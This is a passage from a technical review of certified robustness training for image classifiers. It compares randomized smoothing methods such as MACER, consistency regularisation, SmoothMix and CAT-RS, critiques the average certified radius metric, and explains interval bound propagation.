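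At σ = 0.5, the radius term works poorly with few noisy copies. With λ = 12, ACR was 0.306 for one copy, well below Gaussian training, and rose to 0.589 for two and 0.712 for sixteen. The best λ was 12 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, training began with λ = 0 and switched to 12 after the learning rate dropped.

### Later evaluations

Two groups have since evaluated MACER against the same competing methods. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, used the released networks wherever they could. Sun and colleagues (2025) did the same and retrained a network if no released version existed. The table gives ACR on CIFAR-10 from all three papers. For SmoothAdv, the rows from Jeong and Shin show its best configuration.

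| σ | Evaluation | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Zhai and colleagues | 0.416 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| 0.25 | Jeong and Shin | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | Sun and colleagues | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | Zhai and colleagues | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| 0.5 | Jeong and Shin | 0.525 | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 0.562 | 0.684 | 0.680 |
| 1.0 | Zhai and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
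| 1.0 | Jeong and Shin | 0.542 | 0.785 | 0.744 |
| 1.0 | Sun and colleagues | 0.534 | 0.790 | 0.760 |

MACER leads SmoothAdv at every noise level in the original paper but trails it at every noise level in both later papers. Much of this reversal comes from the choice of test images. Jeong and Shin found that MACER's official code certified 500 consecutive test images by default, and confirmed that this caused the difference from their own figures, which cover the full test set of 10,000. At σ = 0.25, an average over 500 images has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so chance could easily have produced MACER's original lead of 0.018. Zhai and colleagues also used published figures for the other methods where these existed, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same images.

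The comparison also depends on how SmoothAdv is tuned. MACER does worse than SmoothAdv with the best settings from Salman and colleagues' search over several hundred, but not always worse than SmoothAdv with a single default configuration. With eight noise samples, ten attack steps and an attack radius of 1.0, SmoothAdv's ACR was 0.689 at σ = 0.5 and 0.682 at σ = 1.0, compared with 0.691 and 0.744 for MACER.

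Sun and colleagues' Gaussian baseline is stronger for a different reason. They trained it on four noisy copies of each image, while Cohen and colleagues' recipe uses one. The extra copies appear to help at the two lower noise levels, where the baseline is well above Jeong and Shin's figures. At σ = 1.0 the two groups' figures are almost the same, so the extra copies can't explain why the original paper's baseline was only 0.458.

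Even against the stronger baseline, MACER's ACR is higher by 0.043 at σ = 0.25 and by 0.226 at σ = 1.0. Training can therefore achieve most of SmoothAdv's gain in ACR without an inner attack, but later evaluations do not support the claim that MACER outperforms SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10. Neither later evaluation includes MACER on ImageNet, so the only evidence for its lead there is the original figures.

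### Consistency regularisation

Jeong and Shin also proposed an attack-free objective that avoids soft smoothing. They object that soft smoothing rewards higher confidence even when it doesn't change the vote. In the two-class example above, if a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, that class already gets every vote, but a loss based on averaged probabilities keeps pushing the probability towards 1. They found that networks trained with MACER tend to produce very large raw scores.

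Their alternative asks only that the network give similar outputs for all noisy copies of an image. If the output is the same whatever the noise, the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is as large as it can be. The loss adds a term for this to Gaussian training:

(1/m) · Σ [ L(F(x + δᵢ), y) + λ · L(F(x + δᵢ), F̂(x)) ]

F gives the class probabilities, F̂(x) is their average over the m noisy copies, and L is cross-entropy. The left term rewards the correct answer on each copy, as in Gaussian training. The right term uses the average prediction as a target and penalises predictions on individual copies that differ from it.

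For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on two noisy copies of an input. The average is 0.7, and the consistency term, before weighting, is 0.73. If both probabilities were 0.7, the average would be the same, but the term would fall to 0.61. If both were 0.5, they would also agree, but the term would be 0.69, because cross-entropy increases with uncertainty in the average as well as with disagreement. Jeong and Shin tested penalties for disagreement alone and found that, at high weights, these often pushed predictions too close to equal probabilities for all classes.

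The choice of training target also matters. Stability training, an earlier method, trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to make matching predictions on noisy copies. The network must therefore do well on both clean and noisy images, although the smoothed classifier uses only noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, stability training's ACR was slightly below Gaussian training's at all three noise levels: 0.421 against 0.424, 0.521 against 0.525, and 0.526 against 0.542.

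Consistency regularisation needs only two noisy copies per image, and using four or eight made little difference on MNIST. On one GPU at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin measured 4.6 hours for Gaussian training, 8.7 for consistency regularisation, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. MACER also used 9.4 GB of memory, about three times as much as the others. MACER's training time relative to Gaussian training is far lower here than in the original paper, so these ratios depend heavily on the hardware, code and training schedule. SmoothAdv was also faster here because this configuration used two noise samples instead of eight.

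Consistency regularisation, which takes less compute than SmoothAdv, had the higher ACR at σ = 0.5, with 0.737 compared with 0.717 for the best SmoothAdv network and 0.691 for MACER. At σ = 1.0 it reached 0.742, level with MACER and below SmoothAdv's 0.785. Combining consistency regularisation with SmoothAdv raised the ACR to 0.799. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, consistency regularisation came close to SmoothAdv, with 0.809 against 0.825. Sun and colleagues also found that consistency regularisation had a higher ACR than MACER at the two lower noise levels and about the same at σ = 1.0.

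Training fails when the consistency term has too much weight. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% without the term to 92.5% at λ = 20 and 81.6% at λ = 35. At λ = 40, clean accuracy was 11.3%, as was certified accuracy at every radius tested. A network would get these scores if it gave every image the same label, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish the digits.

### Adversarial search returns

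Later methods used adversarial search again, in new ways. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, use it to find nearby points where the smoothed classifier is confident of a wrong class. Such a point has a large certified radius, which limits the original image's radius because the two certified regions cannot overlap. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, average confidence in the strongest wrong class rose from 24% on the original images to 82% on attacked images at a distance of 5, which is higher than the 66% average confidence in the correct class on the original images.

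SmoothMix searches by gradient ascent on the same averaged-probability objective as SmoothAdv, but does not project the result back into a ball around the image. The number and size of the steps still limit how far it can go. The method then trains on a blend of the image x and the point x̃ that the search finds:

x_mix = (1 − t) · x + t · x̃, with target (1 − t) · F̂(x) + t · (equal probability for every class)

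The blending fraction t is random, between 0 and ½. SmoothAdv trains the network to give the attacked image x̃ its original label. SmoothMix instead trains it to become less certain as the input moves from x towards x̃, which may no longer look like the original class. Some attacked images still do, so Jeong and colleagues use only the half of the path nearer to x.

CAT-RS, from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), adjusts training to how well the network classifies each image under noise. It draws M noisy copies of the image and measures the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly. It then draws a number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and trains on the K copies with the lowest losses, or on one copy if K is zero. If the network gets most copies of an image wrong, it therefore trains on only the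 easiest ones.

If K equals M, CAT-RS adds a worst-case term. It searches within a distance ε of each noise vector for noise that moves the prediction furthest from a target, and penalises the worst result among the M copies. The term is always added when the network classifies every copy correctly. When it classifies three out of four correctly, the term is added with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The search changes the noise rather than the image, so it looks for rare noise that would take a vote away from the correct class.

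In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, SmoothMix had an ACR of 0.543, 0.738 and 0.788 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and CAT-RS had 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. CAT-RS had a higher ACR than MACER, consistency regularisation and SmoothAdv at every noise level. SmoothMix had a higher ACR than the two attack-free methods, MACER and consistency regularisation, at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, but was slightly behind consistency regularisation at 0.25. Adversarial search therefore improved ACR most clearly at the higher noise levels.

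## How radius objectives change the trained classifier

Training for a large certified radius changes which images a classifier gets right, as well as how robustly it classifies them. On CIFAR-10, MACER, CAT-RS and similar methods certify more images at large distances than Gaussian training does, but in the most recent comparison they classify fewer images correctly. The radius formula explains much of this. A small improvement in a nearly unanimous vote increases the radius far more than the same improvement in a close vote, and the radius counts as zero when the correct class loses. ACR is the average of this radius over the test set, so it can rise while a classifier gets worse on difficult images.

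### Why easy images gain the most radius

Sun and colleagues call an image easy if the base model labels more than half of its noisy copies correctly, and hard if it labels fewer than half correctly. For an easy image, this share is p_A and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.33 to 3.09, a gain of 0.76. Raising the share of correct copies from 0 to 0.76 adds almost as much, 0.71, all of it after the share passes 0.5.

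The slope of the radius with respect to p_A is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. MACER uses a cut-off to keep this slope finite. The slope overstates the effect on training, because training adjusts the network's raw scores, and a probability close to 1 barely changes when the scores do.

A simplified two-class case shows how far the two effects cancel. Suppose the network gives the correct class the same probability p on every noisy copy, so there is nothing to average. Let u be the raw score of the correct class minus that of the other class, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A small increase in u raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). We can then compare how strongly each objective pushes u upwards:

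cross-entropy: 1 − p

radius: σ · p(1 − p) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

| p | Slope of the radius in p (σ = 1) | Push on u from the radius (σ = 1) | Push on u from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 37.5 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 297 | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The radius objective and cross-entropy both push less on an image as p rises, so even the radius objective pushes hardest on close votes among the images it counts. But cross-entropy's push weakens much faster. An image at p = 0.99 gets 0.61 times the push of one at p = 0.7 under the radius objective, but only 0.03 times under cross-entropy. The radius objective therefore keeps training the network on images it already classifies confidently, where cross-entropy has almost no effect.

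MACER adds a second imbalance, because its radius term is zero for misclassified images. Consider the same two-class case with the settings Zhai and colleagues used at σ = 0.25, including a weight λ of 12, but without the sharpening factor β. An image at p = 0.99 gets a total push of 1.12, nearly all of it from the radius term. That is about twice the push on a narrowly misclassified image at p = 0.45, which gets 0.55, all from cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy alone, the misclassified image would get 55 times as much push as the correctly classified one.

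Real networks show a similar shift. Sun and colleagues divided the average length of the weight gradient for easy images by that for hard images at σ = 0.5. The ratio was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. The other four methods therefore put relatively more weight on easy images than Gaussian training does. The ratio does not predict ACR closely, though, since consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

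CAT-RS has the highest ratio by design, since it trains on only the easiest noisy copies of a hard image and runs its worst-case search only on images the network classifies confidently. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* justifies this by arguing that heavy noise can make some copies impossible to tell apart from other classes, so that a network can label them correctly only by memorising the noise. On this view, forcing the network to fit every copy of a hard image harms its accuracy on new images. Neglecting hard images is therefore a fault only if the network could have learned them under that much noise.

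### How ACR can mislead

Sun and colleagues begin their critique of ACR with a classifier that gives every input the same label. Its vote is always unanimous, so its certified radius on images of that class is the largest that the number of samples allows. With K classes, at least one class makes up 1/K or more of the test set. A classifier that always picks this class has an ACR of at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

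This grows without limit as the number of noise samples, n, increases, so a useless classifier can reach any ACR.

A constant classifier would need an impractical number of samples to reach a high average certified radius (ACR). On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, its ACR is about 0.38 with the usual 100,000 samples, below the 0.534 of Gaussian training. Reaching 0.844, the highest ACR in the paper at that noise level, would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per image. Each certificate would be correct, because no change to an image changes a constant answer. The theorem shows a weakness of using an average, since very large radii on a few images can make up for having no robustness on the rest.

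Even with small sample sizes, ACR can rank a constant classifier above one that classifies every input correctly. Suppose there are two balanced classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, while the other classifier is correct on every input with p_A = 0.9. With 50 samples, the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.565 against 0.544). It falls behind with 100 samples (0.750 against 0.756), but leads again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and stays ahead at larger sample sizes. With 100,000 samples its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's ACR can never exceed 1.28.

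The reversals matter less when papers compare methods with the same number of samples, as most do, than when someone chooses a training method from published ACRs and then deploys it with fewer samples. Images with a lower p_A need more samples to certify, so reducing the number of samples affects some methods more than others.

ACR has strongly influenced the field. Sun and colleagues surveyed general-purpose smoothing methods published at four leading machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten of the papers changed the base model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

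### What changes at small and large radii

Certified accuracy at separate radii shows the trade that ACR combines into one number. These are the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 12.0% |
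| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |

At radius 0, where certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, CAT-RS classifies 6.4% fewer of the test images correctly than Gaussian training, but it certifies 15.8% more of them at a radius of 1.75. Their certified accuracy curves cross at a radius between 0.25 and 0.5. The distribution of p_A shows a similar tradeoff, as the methods with high ACR leave more images with p_A near 0 than Gaussian training does, but also more with p_A near 1. Gaussian training has the most images with p_A above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65, and the other methods have more at higher thresholds.

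The original MACER paper seems to contradict this. Zhai and colleagues reported that MACER had higher clean accuracy than Gaussian training in five of six settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all except CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, MACER reached 64% and Gaussian training 57%. On CIFAR-10, the two papers' results differ partly because their Gaussian baselines differ. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on four noisy copies of each image, and it is about four to six points more accurate than the one in the MACER paper. MACER's apparent gain in clean accuracy may therefore come more from its 16 noisy copies than from its radius term.

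A radius-focused method can raise ACR without losing clean accuracy. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS has the same clean accuracy as Gaussian training (43.6%), higher certified accuracy at every nonzero radius in the comparison, and a higher ACR (1.071 versus 0.875). Judged by clean accuracy, the claim by Sun and colleagues that all such methods sacrifice hard images is therefore too broad, though it fits their CIFAR-10 results well.

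They also state that the higher accuracy at large radii is real progress. Someone who needs a certificate at radius 1.75 is better off with CAT-RS than with Gaussian training, but could not have learned from ACR alone that the improvement was at that radius.

### Raising ACR by concentrating on easy images

If methods raise ACR by concentrating on easy images, a method built only to do that should match them. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding three steps to Gaussian training:

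1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, estimate p_A for each training image from 100 noisy copies. Discard the images below 0.5 at σ = 0.25, or below 0.4 at the higher noise levels. This leaves 91%, 80% and 58% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The number of weight updates stays the same.
2. Every ten epochs, estimate each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies, and use images with a larger radius more often. An image with all 16 copies correct appears about 1.6 times as often as one with the minimum weight.
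3. For each noisy copy that the network labels correctly, take a few PGD steps that change the noise until the network makes a mistake. After each step, scale the noise back to its original length.

Scaling the altered noise to its original length keeps its density unchanged, because the Gaussian density depends only on the length of the noise vector. Unlike the search in CAT-RS, this one can move to any vector of the same length, however far from the original draw. It doesn't alter noisy copies that the network already misclassifies, so it adds difficulty mainly to easy images.

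On CIFAR-10, the modified training reached an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. The lead is clear only at σ = 1.0. Across three random seeds, the mean ACR at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, without the reweighting step, the method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

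The method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.6%, 59.3% and 42.0%, compared with 81.3%, 68.7% and 51.5% for Gaussian training. This supports the central argument, since training that deliberately neglects hard images can match the highest average certified radii (ACRs) while misclassifying more test images.

At σ = 0.25, however, most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the search for damaging noise rather than from discarding hard training images. Discarding hard images alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 but hardly changed clean accuracy, which went from 81.3% to 81.2%. It also raised certified accuracy at every positive radius, for example from 66.7% to 69.3% at a radius of 0.25. Combining it with reweighting left clean accuracy at 81.1%. Only the search lowered clean accuracy substantially, to 76.7% when used alone.

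Discarding lowered clean accuracy more at σ = 1.0, where it removed 42% of the training images. Clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%, while ACR rose from 0.534 to 0.665. The gains at σ = 0.5 are harder to judge because the baseline in this experiment had an ACR of 0.525, well below the 0.562 in the main comparison. The lower figure matches the one Jeong and Shin reported for Gaussian training, so it may come from training on a single noisy copy. Against the stronger baseline, discarding and reweighting together still raised certified accuracy at every positive radius and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.5% compared with 68.7%.

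These results give some support to the argument behind CAT-RS. At low and moderate noise, many of the discarded images seem to have done little to help the network classify new images. However, overall accuracy cannot show whether the network became worse at classifying a particular kind of image.

The strength of the noise search controls the trade-off between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large radii. At σ = 0.5, increasing the maximum number of PGD steps from two to ten lowered clean accuracy from 66.2% to 54.1% and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 from 14.5% to 24.6%. ACR peaked at 0.760 with six steps, but the setting with the highest ACR may not give the balance between radii that an application needs.

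### Shrinking decision regions

Heavy noise can also harm some classes more than others, even when the training objective contains no radius term. In the one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, smoothing entirely removes class B's decision region, the set of inputs that the classifier labels B.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, study the same effect in many dimensions. Suppose a class's decision region fits inside a ball of radius R, in a problem with d input values and c classes. They prove that the region vanishes after smoothing once

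σ > R · √(c/d)

This happens because the noise typically has length about σ√d. Once this is much larger than R, few noisy copies of any point land in the region, so the class's share of the vote falls below 1/c everywhere, which is too small a share to win. For two classes and a ball of radius 1, the region vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 all lie within a ball of radius √d/2. If a class's decision region also lies within that ball, smoothing cannot certify the class at any σ above 0.707, whatever the size of the image. Networks trained at σ = 1.0 do certify images, so the decision regions of the certified classes must extend beyond the ball. Training with Gaussian noise helps extend them, because many of the noisy images have pixel values outside 0 to 1.

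Unbounded regions can also shrink. If a region fits inside a sufficiently narrow cone, its tip moves inward as σ grows. For CIFAR-10, the result covers cones with sides up to about 83° from the axis, so the cone can be quite wide. With only two classes, any region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space shrinks.

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise and compared the classes with the lowest and highest accuracy. The averages over several networks were:

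| σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | ACR | Mean radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

The gap between the classes doubles from 26 to 52 points as σ rises from 0.12 to 1.0. Between σ = 0.5 and 1.0, ACR hardly changes, but the accuracy of the weakest class halves. The mean radius of correctly classified images rises throughout, even as the network comes to misclassify most images of one class.

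Training on noisy images reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. In networks trained only on clean images, smoothing at σ = 0.5 left more than three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes with zero accuracy, partly because the networks had not been trained on noise. During Gaussian training, compact classes have more examples near their boundaries, so the noise tends to expand their regions. This counteracts the shrinkage but does not cancel it exactly, and at high noise one class can expand at the expense of the others.

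More noisy copies per image help only up to a point. At σ = 0.5, the lowest and highest class accuracies were 46% and 84% with one copy, 52% and 81% with 25, and 0% and 87% with 50. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that developers should limit σ and adapt the training noise to the shape of the data.

Sun and colleagues raise a similar concern about radius objectives, with the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns certain faces. Their experiments sort images by p_A, not by class, so they do not show whether radius objectives widen the gap between classes beyond what the noise already does.

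### Better ways to compare methods

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for ACR. The more detailed one is the distribution of p_A, estimated with about 100,000 samples per image. It gives the share of test images whose p_A is above any chosen value, so readers can use it to compute certified accuracy for another sample budget without rerunning the network.

For example, with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 samples, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of about 0.69. Their network meets this on 36.5% of CIFAR-10 test images. With 100 samples and α = 0.01, the required p_A rises to 0.81. According to the distribution, 31.6% of images reach this value, so sampling 100 times should certify that share on average.

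One classifier is better than another under every budget only if it has more images above each value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. By this standard, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 and both SmoothMix and MACER at σ = 1.0. In many other pairs, neither classifier is better under every budget. Comparing them by a single number would be more convenient but would hide this trade-off.

The other recommendation is to choose a radius first and report the best certified accuracy that a method achieves there at any noise level. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, it gives:

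| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Easy-image training | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

Radius objectives do better in this comparison than in one at a single noise level. MACER and CAT-RS do worse than Gaussian training only at radius 0, and they lead by ten points or more at radius 1.0. Much of their apparent weakness at small radii came from testing networks with more noise than those radii need. Gaussian training might still do better at radius 0.25 with a σ below 0.25, which the comparison does not include.

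### Choosing the noise for each image

A developer who picks one σ still has to give up either small-radius accuracy or large radii. The best σ varies from image to image, so a system could choose it separately for each one. But an attacker's change to the image might also change which σ the system chooses, and the standard theorem assumes that σ stays the same.

Some earlier methods stored regions of fixed σ around the test images they had already seen, which made an answer depend on earlier inputs. Other work, based on the Neyman–Pearson argument, found that σ could vary only slightly between inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses the Lipschitz argument instead and proves that the usual certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, however much it varies elsewhere.

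Their method smooths two models in turn. One model, the selector, chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, by a vote over noisy copies of the image. Its own noise level is fixed, so the usual formula gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change. The classifier then votes on the label using the chosen σ, which gives a second radius R_c. The final certificate is

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

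If the choice of σ is stable up to 0.8 and the label is stable up to 1.1, the certified radius is 0.8. Either certificate could fail by chance, so each receives half of the allowed error probability. At σ = 1.0, with 100,000 samples of which 99% agree, this split reduces the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the selector, the method estimates each training image's certified radius R at every available σ and gives the most weight to the σ with the largest radius. The weights are proportional to e^R, so they also reflect how much radius a wrong choice would lose. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the weights are about 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, and training strongly favors the middle value. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are nearly equal. A consistency penalty makes the selector's choice more stable under noise. The selector's training leaves out images with a radius of zero at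 every σ, so the method does little for the hardest images.

The results show a wider range of useful radii but no free improvement. The experiments use classifiers that first remove noise with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning the classifier for the chosen noise levels, dual smoothing compares with unadapted classifiers at a fixed σ as follows:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
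|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing beats a fixed σ of 1.0 at every radius in the table, and by more than 20 points at radius 0. A fixed σ of 0.5 is better than dual smoothing up to a radius of 1.25, but with the 10,000 samples used here it cannot certify anything beyond about 1.6. Choosing σ for each image therefore makes sense when one system must certify at both small and large radii, while a suitable fixed σ is better if only one radius matters.

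The same is true on ImageNet. Dual smoothing certifies 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 64.4% at the smaller radius, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies 24.0% at the larger one. Compared with Multiscale, an earlier method that uses the largest σ able to certify an image, dual smoothing certifies 4.8 percentage points more images at a radius of 0.5 and 7.0 points more at 1.0, but 8.2 points fewer at 2.0.

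Certification takes about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing, at 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1. On ImageNet, preparing the selector's training data is a larger computational load, taking 42 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours.

The selector can also choose between separately trained classifiers, because the theorem does not require the same network at every σ. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it sent each image either to a network fine-tuned for σ = 0.25 or to the network from easy-image training for σ = 1.0. The system balanced small and large radii better with these classifiers than with weaker ones. A network that does poorly on hard images can therefore still be useful for large radii if the selector sends the hard images to another network.

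## Training on interval bounds, alone and combined with attacks

Randomized smoothing certifies ℓ2 distances. For ℓ∞ limits, most certified training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs and trains on those bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation and gives some of the loosest bounds, yet training with it usually gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. Training with IBP alone also greatly lowers clean accuracy. Later methods therefore combine IBP with attacks, which improves both clean and certified accuracy when the perturbation limit ε is small, but the training loss is then no longer a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss.

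### Passing intervals through a network

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each input value x lies somewhere between x − ε and x + ε. IBP takes these intervals and computes an interval for every neuron in the next layer, then for the layer after that, and so on to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. An affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds offsets b, changes them as follows:

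new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. They appear because a neuron's value is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper bounds and inputs with negative weights are at their lower bounds. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the interval from l to u becomes the one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

The linear classifier from the start of the report, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5, can serve as a single neuron. For the input (0.6, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, the interval of its possible values has centre 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 and radius 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it runs from 0.1 to 0.7. A ReLU leaves this interval unchanged, but would turn an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 into one from 0 to 0.4.

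The whole calculation takes about as much compute as two forward passes, one with the original weights and one with their absolute values. This is less than a single PGD step takes.

### From output bounds to a loss

IBP gives an interval for each class's raw score at the output. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the worst combination of these scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Because it is an ordinary function of the weights, gradient descent can lower it directly, without an inner attack.

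Gowal and colleagues show why this matters with an image of a handwritten 8. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change a small network's prediction, so a loss based on PGD would have treated the image as safe. But an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a 2.

The upper bound can be far too high, however. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes

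y = 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The two ReLU terms cancel, so y is always 1. Interval arithmetic puts x₁ + x₂ between −2 and 2 and each ReLU between 0 and 2. It then combines the highest value of one ReLU with the lowest value of the other, although the two are always equal, so it puts y between −1 and 3. If y is the margin of the correct class over one other class, the network is perfectly robust, but IBP can't prove it because its lower bound on y is negative. The true worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31, while the IBP loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31.

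Gowal and colleagues remove some of this slack at the last layer by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. Suppose a single ReLU with output h, between 0 and 2, feeds two class scores, 1 + h and h. Bounding the scores separately gives intervals from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting first gives (1 + h) − h = 1, which is exact. This does not help when the slack comes from two separate neurons, as in the formula for y.

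### Keeping the bounds under control

Slack builds up quickly with depth. If every neuron in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, the radius grows tenfold, because 100 × 0.1 = 10. The values themselves stay about the same size, because terms with random signs mostly cancel. If we ignore the ReLUs, six such layers widen the intervals a millionfold. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect on real networks before training. The IBP loss of PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in work on adversarial training, was more than 10¹⁰ times that of networks with five and seven layers.

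Training on such a loss from the start fails, so Gowal and colleagues introduced it gradually. Their full loss is

κ · L(clean scores, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores, y)

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that the slow increase in ε was necessary and that changing κ helped clean accuracy. They also found that training with a larger ε than is used in testing can make the network more robust on new images. With this schedule, IBP raised the best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%.

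The original schedule raised ε over hundreds of epochs (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). According to Mao and colleagues, Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with three changes. They scaled the initial weights so that the bounds grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and added a penalty early in training to control how many ReLUs are active. They also put batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from the current batch, before every ReLU. Nearly all later IBP methods use these changes.

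### What interval training does to the network

Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training until the loose bound becomes much tighter. The example with two ReLUs shows two ways this can happen. Halving the first-layer weights keeps the contribution of x₁ + x₂ between −1 and 1, which shrinks the interval for y to [0, 2]. Subtracting 2 from the input to each ReLU makes both inactive for every allowed input, which shrinks the interval to the single value 1. Neither change affects the output here, but in a useful network the weights and active neurons carry information about the image, so shrinking the weights or switching off neurons can reduce accuracy.

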